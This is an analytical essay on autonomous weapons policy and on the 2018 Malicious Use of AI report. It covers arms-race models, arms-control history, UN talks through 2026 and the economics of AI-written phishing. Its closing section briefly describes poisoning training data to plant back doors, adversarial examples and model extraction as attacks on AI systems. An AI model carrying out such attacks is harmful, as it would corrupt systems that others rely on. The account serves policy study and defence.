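| **X refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, $b$ |
| **X builds** | $b$, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Y builds, X gets 2 by building and only 1 by refraining, so X builds too. This is step 1, and it holds for any $b$. But the prospects for a treaty depend heavily on $b$. If $b$ is 4, each power wants to build even when the other refrains, so a treaty needs enforcement. If $b$ is 2.5, neither wants to build first, and they mainly need a way to reassure each other.

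Russell told diplomats in Geneva that the great powers should oppose these weapons out of self-interest, which amounts to saying that $b$ is low. A country with aircraft carriers gains little from inventing a weapon that every small state can soon copy. Steps 2 and 3, which describe the harm, therefore also give the strongest governments a selfish reason to sign a ban.

In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), Jai Galliott objected that such weapons were nothing new. Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against them, pointed to the automatic guns that defend Australian warships. If those guns count, step 1 looks doubtful, because navies have had them for decades without a catastrophic arms race. But guns that shoot down incoming missiles pose little threat to anyone who isn't attacking, so rivals have less reason to respond to them. Walsh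 replied in The Conversation that the novelty of the weapons was irrelevant. Governments banned landmines after armies already had them, and blinding lasers after China and the United States had developed them.

Galliott also argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. This is true and matters for deciding whom to blame. But it is equally true of poison gas, which is banned, so it can't be a reason against a ban.

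By late 2026 something like an arms race was under way, but step 1 only partly explains it. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish its attack without a link still works when jammed, so an army would want one even if its enemy had no autonomous weapons. Governments may therefore feel pressure to build these weapons even if no major power has pushed ahead first. Diplomats have been more cautious about saying the race has begun. The UN resolution quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) mentions only "the risk of an emerging arms race".

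Some signatories feared a different outcome from the one the letter described. George Dvorsky, who had signed it, wrote in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that AI systems more intelligent than people might one day fight each other too fast for anyone to follow or control. That possibility may be a good reason for a ban, but it depends on machines far more capable than the quadcopters in the letter. Galliott suspected that many people had signed because they feared sentient robots. Walsh answered that "stupid AI" in a weapon would be bad enough.

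### Cheap and common

The comparison with nuclear weapons is the easiest part of the argument to defend. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and inspectors can look for, while a small drone needs motors, a battery, a camera and a chip, which factories already make for toys and phones.

The comparison with the Kalashnikov is less straightforward, because a cheap weapon can spread only if someone supplies it. The rifle is cheap and simple, but it also spread because the Soviet Union licensed its allies to make it and gave away large numbers.

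Ukrainian factories now build huge numbers of small attack drones for a few hundred dollars each. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Deen also cites a New York Times report that drones had made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. In Sudan's civil war, one drone attack killed more than 150 people, according to a Sudanese official.

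People still pilot most of these drones or give them a fixed destination, so step 2 is confirmed for drones in general but not yet for autonomous ones. But making them autonomous mainly requires software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Unless good targeting turns out to need expensive sensors or chips, an autonomous drone should soon cost little more than a piloted one.

A few months before the letter, a contributor to The Diplomat (2015) had noted the same combination of cheap hardware and freely available software, and the same danger from terrorists. But the contributor opposed a ban, arguing that one without effective enforcement would undermine the more realistic option of regulating the weapons. So someone can accept steps 2 and 3 and still reject step 5.

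### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that dramatised steps 2 and 3. In it, a cheerful executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the person's head and sets off an explosive charge. The drones are meant for armies, but unknown attackers get hold of them and murder politicians and students.

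Thomas Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, objected that the villains of the film were the humans who used the robots unlawfully. This is a fair description of the film but a strange criticism, because the signatories were worried about those humans, and treaties against other weapons also exist because of what people would do with them.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US directive on autonomous weapons, made a more serious criticism. In an article excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), the Washington think tank where he then worked, he called the film "very much science fiction". He thought its story depended on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments could not keep the drones from terrorists, and that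 terrorists could organise attacks on that scale.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered Scharre point by point. In his reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react to it.

The question of defences is partly one of arithmetic. Suppose an attacker wants $K$ drones to reach their targets, and defences stop a share $s$ of those launched. The attacker then needs

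$$N = \frac{K}{1-s}.$$

For 1,000 hits at an invented price of \$500 a drone:

| Share stopped | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | \$0.5 million |
| 90% | 10,000 | \$5 million |
| 99% | 100,000 | \$50 million |

A rich terrorist group might raise \$5 million, but it would find it much harder to buy, arm, test and launch 10,000 aircraft without anyone noticing. A government could do all this in its own factories. Even imperfect defences therefore protect people better from terrorists than from armies.

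Air defences hardly protect people from their own rulers, because a dictator who turns drones on protesters controls those defences. Scharre's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the terrorist scenario in step 3, which the film made most vivid, and least to the dictator scenario.

Machines that search for victims would let a few people carry out ethnic killings that now require many willing helpers. Such killings have never required advanced technology. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many killers used machetes, but the organisers had to recruit very large numbers of people to take part. The machines would make mistakes in identifying members of a group, though this might not deter someone prepared to commit mass murder.

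Scharre acknowledged the danger of armed drones. He noted that in a few weeks around the start of 2018, non-state attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker, and he expected more such attacks. Russia said it had stopped all 13 drones, some of them by electronic interference, but interference would work less well against a drone that steers by its own camera.

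Nine years after the film, nobody is known to have carried out an attack like the one it shows. Scharre was right about that, but no government is known to have mass-produced palm-sized killer drones either, so his doubts about whether governments could keep them from terrorists remain untested. The evidence from Ukraine on defences is mixed. Soldiers hang nets over roads, jam signals and ram drones with other drones. These measures save many lives, yet drones still cause most of the casualties. The evidence from Sudan on state control is more worrying. The paramilitary force fighting the army there has long-range drones that it could hardly have developed alone. This suggests that a weapon can spread, as the Kalashnikov did, because a government chooses to supply it rather than because one fails to guard it.

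### Could armed robots spare civilians?

In step 4, these dangers are weighed against the soldiers' lives that machines would save. The critics added that machines might also kill fewer civilians, which would be a larger benefit.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had argued for years that armed robots could reduce civilian casualties. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot sooner. Arkin wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that he was not averse to a ban but wanted research to continue for the time being. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, gave a simpler example in the New York Times in August 2015. A landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, but a mine with an inexpensive camera might distinguish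 a child from a soldier.

Ackerman thought robots could follow the rules that tell soldiers when to shoot, which depend on whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at them or has already fired. He argued that passengers are better off letting a driverless car drive if it is even 5% safer than a human, and that people might likewise have a duty to develop armed robots if the robots could reduce casualties. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* similarly calls it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might bring.

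The critics' best argument is that robots could obey the rules of war better than soldiers do, but this depends on who uses the robots. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum that if trained soldiers from law-abiding countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, it is odd to expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey them. A buyer who dislikes a weapon's ethical software can also try to remove it. Vanderelst and Winfield's small robot in Bristol became harmful after a change to one line of its code.

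The signatories also replied that a government risking machines instead of its own soldiers would go to war more readily. Ackerman answered that killing has been getting easier since somebody first threw a rock instead of walking up and throwing a punch. But that doesn't show that making it even easier would be harmless.

The two effects can be compared directly. Suppose autonomous weapons reduce the deaths in each war by a share $r$ and increase the number of wars by a share $x$. Total deaths fall only if

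$$(1+x)(1-r) < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x < \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If the weapons made each war 30% less deadly, they would save lives overall as long as the number of wars rose by less than about 43%. That is a large increase, so Arkin's argument could hold despite the signatories' reply if robots did spare civilians. But the calculation leaves out assassinations, massacres and repression outside wars, which are the main subject of step 3.

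Nobody has good values for $r$ or $x$. But the test near Bakhmut, in which drones were set to destroy everything they encountered, suggests that an army under pressure may use such weapons before an ethical version is ready.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, took a position between the two sides. He told Gizmodo that some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are unethical because they are inseparable from their use, but he wasn't sure that killer robots were among them. He sympathised with a ban but found it hard to see how one could work, since "any AI research could be co-opted into the service of war".

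### The record of arms control

UN weapons bans have a more mixed record than either side of the debate suggested. Galliott called them "virtually useless" and suggested asking anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous" (quoted in Tegmark 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*). Walsh replied that the UN had banned several weapons "very successfully" and that stigma had limited their use even where countries broke a ban or never joined it.

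| Weapon | Ban agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1972 | Very little use in war, but the Soviet Union joined and secretly ran an enormous programme |
| Chemical | 1993 | Members had destroyed all the stockpiles they declared by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | No known use on a battlefield |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | Members destroyed tens of millions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries have left |

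Weapons bans are clearly not "virtually useless". Walsh counted 46 million mines destroyed by 2015, and those mines can no longer injure anyone. But Walsh was too generous about the biological weapons treaty, because the Soviet programme was one of the largest violations in the history of arms control and the treaty had no inspectors to discover it.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent in timing, because governments adopted it before any army had used the weapons widely. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty that governs the talks on autonomous weapons. The ban was also easy to accept because it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had many other ways to disable a soldier, so $b$ in the earlier model was low.

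Autonomous weapons are much more attractive, and cheating would be easy to hide. Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for traces of nerve agent. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner might be able to turn the first into the second with a software update. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability $p$, and being caught costs the cheat $L$, then a power gains nothing by cheating on a partner who complies only if

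$$pL \ge b-3.$$

With $b=4$ and $L=2$, inspectors must catch at least half of all cheats. If they can catch only one in ten, $L$ must rise to 10, which would require governments to agree on sanctions far harsher than those they usually impose on a major power.

This partly supports Wallace's word "dangerous", since honest countries might disarm while others cheated. The danger is smaller than it sounds, though, because the letter would have let honest countries keep piloted drones, defensive systems and everything else in their arsenals. They would give up an advantage, perhaps an important one in a war with heavy jamming, but they would not be defenceless.

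Several critics preferred regulation. Tom Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, and Vincent Müller had argued in their 2014 policy memo *Killer Robots: Regulate, Don't Ban* for technical standards and clear responsibility for those who deploy the weapons. The day after the letter appeared, CNAS (2015) published a commentary advising governments to agree on a definition first and then set standards for human control. Armies that want the weapons might accept regulation, but it doesn't avoid the problem of inspection and may make it worse. To check that a weapon distinguishes civilians from fighters as well as a soldier does, inspectors would need access to its software, test results and a good deal of secret information about how its owner intends to use it.

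The history of landmines also shows that a nearby war can weaken a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban. They had joined when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, so stigma probably works best on weapons that countries don't think they will need.

### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots recorded. The UN General Assembly then adopted its first resolution on the subject. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports 152 countries in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions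 in 2025. At the committee stage in 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities are very large, but the countries were not voting for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) explains that the 2024 resolution created a new forum for discussing the weapons. The 2025 resolution asked governments to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Fewer countries support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour halfway through the decisive conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

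Which countries opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained matters more than the vote totals. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 15 abstentions included China, India, Israel and Türkiye, which all have substantial arms industries. Ukraine also abstained, as did Poland and the three Baltic states, which were about to leave the mine ban treaty.

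American policy hardened over the same period. In 2015 Walsh listed the US Department of Defense, "for the time being", among the supporters of a ban, although the department's directive allowed autonomous weapons with high-level approval. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) did not name the United States among the opponents or abstainers. In December 2025 the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a companion resolution on military uses of AI, which only arranged for informal discussions. The United Nations reported that the resolution passed with 167 votes.

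The talks in Geneva move more slowly because all 128 members of the Convention must agree. In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Eleven years earlier, CNAS had called defining these weapons the first task. At the time, some governments thought that existing weapons were autonomous, while the British thought such weapons might never exist.

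The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights, and the delegates never formally adopted an agenda, so they spent the week in informal meetings. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now and preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase from the 2015 letter (ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026)). According to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules soon.

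The delegates finished after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates also avoided the word "negotiate" and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

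Reporters described this result as both a dead end and a new path. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the next stage should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones governments can regulate. A diplomat who favoured new laws told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Both descriptions are defensible, because governments now have a deadline and a definition, which they lacked before, but any one of them can still block an agreement.

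The aim has also moved towards the critics' position. Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Simpson and Müller could accept much of that, though they would disagree about how many weapons should be banned.

If the talks under the Convention fail again, the countries that want a treaty could write one outside it. Governments did this for landmines, and again for cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. Rauf thought a similar step would depend on progress by 2028 and on whether enough countries had the will to take it. No single government could veto such a treaty, but the leading producers could stay out. Its effect would then depend on the stigma that Walsh described. Stigma might discourage exports to militias and dictators, which would weaken step 3. It would do less to stop the race in step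 1, because the governments most likely to race would not have signed.

### A company's red line

Without a treaty, some limits on autonomous weapons come from the companies that supply the software. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave the company until 27 February to permit all lawful uses. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk.

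Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but said that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. As models improve, Anthropic's objection weakens but the argument in the 2015 letter gets stronger, because reliable and inexpensive weapons would be more useful to the people in step 3.

Tegmark responded to the ultimatum by urging lawmakers to write the red lines into law, saying that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". A company can change its policy, and the military can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day of the deadline.

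## How the 2018 report derived its three changes in threats

The 2018 report on malicious use covers autonomous weapons as well as fraud, hacking, drones and propaganda. Brundage and colleagues wanted one argument that would apply to all of these, so they started from general properties of AI and asked how each would help an attacker. One of their examples is a swarm of drones that recognises faces and kills chosen people in a crowd. Paul Scharre, one of the report's 26 authors, had called a film about such drones science fiction but agreed that the technology was feasible.

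### The Oxford workshop

The report came out of a workshop titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants then discussed possible attacks and defences in small groups. Some of them met again the next day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

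The report names 36 participants. Sixteen of them became authors, and the other ten authors joined later. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions among the authors, and OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) describes almost a year of joint work. The participants included experts on drones and counterterrorism, but none is listed as working for a police force, a bank or a government agency. That may be one reason the report reasons from the properties of AI to possible crimes and makes little use of records of actual crime.

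The Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work, as it had for Yampolskiy's classification.

Brundage and colleagues admitted that "many disagreements" remained among them and thought that only more data would resolve many of these. They did not say what they disagreed about, so a reader can't tell whether all 26 authors supported a particular forecast or only a bare majority did. They agreed on the five-year limit, so their forecasts run to early 2023.

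### What counted as malicious

Brundage and colleagues said they defined malicious use only "loosely", by the aim of undermining security, and they judged harm from the victim's point of view. Taken literally, this could make the police malicious users when they use face recognition to find a burglar, since the burglar does not want to be found.

Brundage and colleagues can't have meant this, because they counted police use of face recognition among the defences. But they also counted surveillance by repressive governments among the threats, and the same cameras can catch both burglars and dissidents. To separate the two cases, a reader has to decide which governments and laws are legitimate, and the definition doesn't help with that. Brundage and colleagues seem to have known this, since they remarked in a side note that much of the report would still make sense to people with other ideas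 of what is malicious.

Other people have filled the gap in different ways. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, names the attackers as "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists", but its photograph shows a Royal Air Force Reaper drone at Kandahar. Malik (2018) remarked in an Observer column, *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, that drones kill and maim people mainly in the "war on terror". Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter stretched the word further by listing "unintended AI outcomes" as a type of malicious abuse, which leaves little difference between malice and accident. A government and its critics could both endorse the 2018 report, each thinking that the threats it describes come from the other side.

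Brundage and colleagues left out mass unemployment and harm that arises between actors without malice, such as careless races between developers or a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons react too fast for anyone to stop it. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the report.

A year later, one of the 26 returned to what the report had left out. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents misses structural risk, which arises from the situation that many actors are in. They pointed to the worry that AI will help hackers more than defenders. If governments believe this, each has a reason to break into its rivals' networks before the rivals break into its own. The break-in is malicious use by the 2018 definition, but the pressure behind it belongs to the excluded category,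 and arresting the hackers would not remove it. The exclusion therefore also leaves out some causes of the threats that the report does cover.

The criminologists Hart, Bavin and Lynes (2025) make a broader complaint in *Artificial Intelligence, Capitalism, and the Logic of Harm*. They regard the concern about malicious actors as "sensationalist" and would rather study how AI changes work, government and social control. For instance, an employer who uses software to watch staff more closely falls outside the 2018 definition as long as the aim is profit. This is a reasonable objection to a field that studies only malicious use, but it has less force against a single report that said what it was leaving out.

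### Six properties, three changes

The first of the six properties is that AI is dual-use.

AI systems are also commonly efficient and scalable, as Brundage and colleagues defined those words. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if more computing power or more copies would let it do the task many more times. A face-recognition program might take months and a lot of money to develop, but it could then monitor a thousand cameras for much less than a thousand guards would cost.

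AI can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go, and according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, there appeared to be no reason in principle why human performance should be the limit in most other tasks. AI can also increase anonymity and psychological distance, because an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim. It spreads quickly because, although powerful computers cost money, researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, and many published their code. AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, such as vulnerability to data poisoning and adversarial examples.

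From these properties Brundage and colleagues derived three changes:

| Change | In detail | Supporting properties |
|---|---|---|
| Existing threats expand | More people can afford to attack | Efficient; quick to spread |
| | Each attacker can attack more often | Efficient and scalable |
| | More targets become worth attacking | Follows from the two rows above |
| | People become more willing to attack | Anonymity and distance |
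| New threats appear | Attacks that no person could carry out | Exceeds human ability |
| | Attacks on the defenders' own AI | New weaknesses |
| The typical attack changes | More effective | Efficient and scalable; exceeds human ability |
| | More finely targeted | Efficient and scalable |
| | Harder to attribute | Anonymity |
| | More often aimed at AI systems | New weaknesses, and wider use of AI |

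Dual-use doesn't appear in the last column because Brundage and colleagues did not cite it for any of the three changes. It is more like a precondition for them. If AI could do only harmless tasks, making it cheaper or easier to copy would not help an attacker.

Some of the steps are stronger than others. It is nearly self-evident that people can do more of something when it becomes cheaper and easier to copy. The claim about willingness needs evidence, and Brundage and colleagues pointed out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and fire, often develop post-traumatic stress. Perhaps an attacker who didn't have to watch would feel less and attack more readily. But feeling stress after killing doesn't show that the operators became less willing to kill.

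The argument for new threats has a similar gap. One of its examples is malware that has to act alone because nobody can send it instructions, as Stuxnet did inside computers in Iran's nuclear program that had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet did this without machine learning, so acting without instructions was already possible, and AI would at most let malware cope with situations its makers had not foreseen.

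### What a cheaper message changes

Brundage and colleagues used spear phishing as their main example of an expanding threat. They explained the economics in words, but the reasoning is easier to check with numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose that a fraudulent message costs $c$ to prepare and send, succeeds with probability $p$, and brings in $V$ if it succeeds. It pays on average if

$$pV > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad V > \frac{c}{p}.$$

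A fraudster might spend \$30 worth of time researching a victim and writing a convincing letter, and one letter in twenty might work. The fraud is then profitable only if each successful letter brings in more than \$600. If software can write an equally good letter for \$0.05, that threshold falls to \$1.

| Message | Cost | Success rate | Pays if the victim is worth more than | Average result with a victim worth \$100 |
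|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | \$0.001 | 0.1% | \$1 | Gain of about \$0.10 |
| Tailored by a person | \$30 | 5% | \$600 | Loss of \$25 |
| Tailored by software | \$0.05 | 5% | \$1 | Gain of \$4.95 |

Without the software, a fraudster has to choose between sending a generic message to many people and sending tailored messages, which succeed more often, to a few. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, call this the choice between breadth and depth, and say that attackers could almost never have both. With the software, the fraudster can reach as many people as with a generic message and succeed as often as with a tailored one.

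The same numbers explain the other parts of the expansion. A budget of \$3,000 buys 100 letters from a person or 60,000 from software, so existing fraudsters can attack far more often. Someone with \$50 can send 1,000 letters instead of one. Brundage and colleagues added that attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

But the message is only one of the costs. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an older article about crime for profit, argues that the costs of finding suitable victims and turning access into money must also be counted. Turning access into money is hard because banks can reverse most transfers. A thief with a stolen password therefore often needs a "money mule", who receives the money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can do only one or two such jobs.

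Suppose this step costs \$200 for each success. A letter is then profitable if $p(V-200) > c$. Although the letter has become 600 times cheaper, the minimum value of a victim falls only by a factor of about four, from \$800 to \$201. As long as people have to do the rest of the work, its cost limits how far the threat can expand.

The cost of finding victims changes the result in the other direction. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would fall for the letter and yield \$600. At \$30 a letter, the fraudster needs one success in 20 to break even. That requires finding a sign about 500 times more common among suitable victims than among everyone else, which is very hard. At \$0.05 a letter, one success in 12,000 is enough, so the fraudster can skip the search, write to everybody, and make an average of one cent per letter.

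The cost of attacks may help explain why most people have escaped harm despite careless habits. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), an attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally be able to guess their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Cheap software that reads people's public posts could remove that protection.

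Brundage and colleagues defined efficiency by comparison with a person, so an AI system can meet their definition and still cost more than conventional software. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million Enron emails for passwords and similar secrets. A language model found about twice as many passwords as conventional software, with fewer false alarms, but it cost roughly \$60 to \$100, compared with \$1.50 for the conventional software. They calculated that the language model was still worth using if a password was worth more than \$0.40, and they expected its price to keep falling.

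### If defences improve too

Brundage and colleagues expected all three changes only "absent the development of adequate defenses". This condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because if attacks don't increase, adequate defences could be the reason.

The condition also matters in the fraud example. If a filter stops a share $s$ of the letters, and the mules are left out again, the fraud pays when

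$$V > \frac{c}{p(1-s)}.$$

A filter that stops 99% of the software's letters raises the minimum value of a victim from \$1 to \$100. To bring the minimum back to \$600, the filter would have to stop 599 of every 600 letters. That is a demanding standard, but a filter is also software and can be as efficient and scalable as the program that writes the letters. Brundage and colleagues made this point, using spam filters as an example, and left open the long-run balance between attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats that balance as an open question.

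So efficiency and scalability don't by themselves favour the attacker. The attacker's advantage has to come from something else, most likely that many victims never get the defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that are slow to adopt new technology. It cites earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two of the 2018 report's 26 co-authors, who found that when both sides invest little in cybersecurity, further investment by both tends to help the attacker. Any optimistic result for higher levels of investment assumes that the defender does invest. Brundage and colleagues worried about similar victims, namely small firms, poor states and individuals. Their three changes are therefore more convincing as a forecast for these victims than for a large bank.

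### Overlapping changes

The line between an expanded threat and a new one is blurred. Brundage and colleagues called an attack new if it uses AI for tasks that would be impractical for people. Yet they counted mass spear phishing as an expansion, although they called it "currently infeasible" and no organisation could employ enough people to write a personal letter to every adult in France. They also classed imitating a voice with software as new, when a good impressionist can do the same. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) follows the report in saying that misuse changes in both "kind" and "degree", but a large enough change in degree can have the same effect on victims as a change in kind.

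The overlap does little harm to the argument, since a threat can be serious under either heading. But it might mislead someone choosing a remedy into assuming that old defences will be enough against an expanded threat, when a bank clerk who can spot one false letter a day may not be able to catch a thousand.

The third change overlaps with the other two, because attacks on AI systems appear both as a new threat and as part of the typical attack. But it is also a separate claim about the proportions of different kinds of attack. Suppose fraudsters send a million generic messages and a thousand tailored ones, and AI multiplies both numbers by 100. The threat has expanded, but the typical message is as generic as before. For the typical attack to change, tailored messages must increase faster than generic ones. The fraud example suggests they would, because generic messages were already almost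 free and AI mainly reduces the cost of tailored ones.

"Finely targeted" also has two meanings in the report. It can mean that attackers choose their victims more carefully, or that they tailor the attack more closely to each victim. Brundage and colleagues expected both, but elsewhere they predicted that cheap spear phishing would make attackers "less discriminate" about whom they attack. The second meaning seems right for fraud, because a fraudster can write to everybody and still personalize each message. Careful choice of victims matters more to killers and repressive governments, who want to harm particular people.

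### Are the attacks harder to attribute?

OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the three changes included the lower costs, the new threats and only one of the four changes in the typical attack, the difficulty of attribution. That change was probably the least well supported of the four. Brundage and colleagues derived it from the premise that AI can increase anonymity, and illustrated it with the example of an assassin who stays away from the scene.

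That assassin avoids witnesses, but the weapon may leave parts, purchase records and software for investigators to examine. AI can also reduce anonymity. Brundage and colleagues expected police to use it to recognise faces and analyse social networks, and thought states' growing ability to detect crime would be a key variable. The conclusion is about how investigations will usually turn out, but the premise covers only what AI can do for an attacker.

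Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considered how AI could make cyberattacks either harder or easier to attribute. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write their programs, the programs contain fewer clues to who made them. An attacker could also tell the AI to imitate somebody else's style. But investigators can use AI to combine evidence from more sources. Even if an AI carries out the whole attack, some clues survive, such as the motive, the ownership of the computers involved and the communications of whoever gave the order. Faster attribution would be valuable in itself, because attribution now often takes months or years, and by then the public may have lost interest. Lohn did not say which effect would be larger.

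### A "lurid laundry list"?

Early reviewers paid more attention to the scenarios than to the derivation. Simonite (2018), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, an article for Wired, described the report as an "unpleasant and sometimes lurid laundry list". Some of the stories are lurid, such as the one in which a cleaning robot follows a finance minister's own robots into the ministry and blows up beside her. The derivation connects the items, so "laundry list" is a less fair description of it. But Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and did not rank the threats by expected harm, so a reader can't tell from the scenarios whether to worry more about the robot or about a fraudulent email. They said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen.

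Malik preferred the report to apocalyptic warnings about AI because it dealt with "sharper forms" of problems that people already had. He still thought it blamed technology too readily. If a robot can carry a bomb into a ministry, he argued, so can a person, and the real fault is that nobody checked for explosives. He also said the authorities had spent two decades worrying about sophisticated weapons such as "dirty bombs", while terrorists increasingly drove cars into crowds.

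The argument about the robot is only partly right. A check for explosives would stop both bombers, but someone who carries a bomb up to a minister will probably die or be caught, while the robot's owner can stay at home. The scenario depends on this property of anonymity and distance. Malik's point about cars is harder to answer. The fraud example assumes an attacker who wants money and takes up any cheaper method that pays. A terrorist who already has a car may gain little from a clever robot, and terrorism may be limited by how few people want to commit it. If so, falling costs would expand fraud much more than terrorism, though the report applies the same reasoning to both.

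Malik's last objection was to the remedies. He feared that people would accept more state surveillance to keep AI safe, or let a select few decide who may read certain research, and asked whether this might also be a dystopia. Brundage and colleagues had conceded part of this. After listing police use of AI among the defences, they added that such advances "will not help prevent authoritarian abuses of AI".

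## Digital security: automated phishing, hacking and attacks on AI systems

Brundage and colleagues divided their forecasts into digital, physical and political security. The digital forecasts concern attacks on computers and their users. Fraud and hacking were already large criminal businesses in 2018, so the question was what AI would add and how soon.

### The forecasts

Brundage and colleagues expected tailored phishing on a large scale. A program would read people's online posts and write them messages that seemed to come from someone they knew, in that person's style. Later, chatbots might win a victim's trust over a long conversation, and perhaps pose as another person in a video call.

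"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) also predicted that AI would speed up the search for software flaws that let intruders in. Hacking programs would choose targets better, avoid detection and respond when the victim's behaviour changed. Programs that adapt during an intrusion are harder to stop than ordinary malware, which mostly follows fixed rules and can be blocked once defenders work them out.

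Criminals would also use AI to automate routine work, such as processing payments and talking to victims of ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. AI could estimate people's wealth and willingness to pay from their online behaviour. Large numbers of programs that clicked and browsed like people could overwhelm a website and block its real users.

The remaining digital forecasts concerned attacks on AI systems. Attackers might use adversarial examples, or poison a system's training data to create a back door, so that the system works normally until it receives a signal the attacker chose. In model extraction, an attacker sends a system many inputs and uses the outputs to reconstruct it, without breaking into the computer it runs on.

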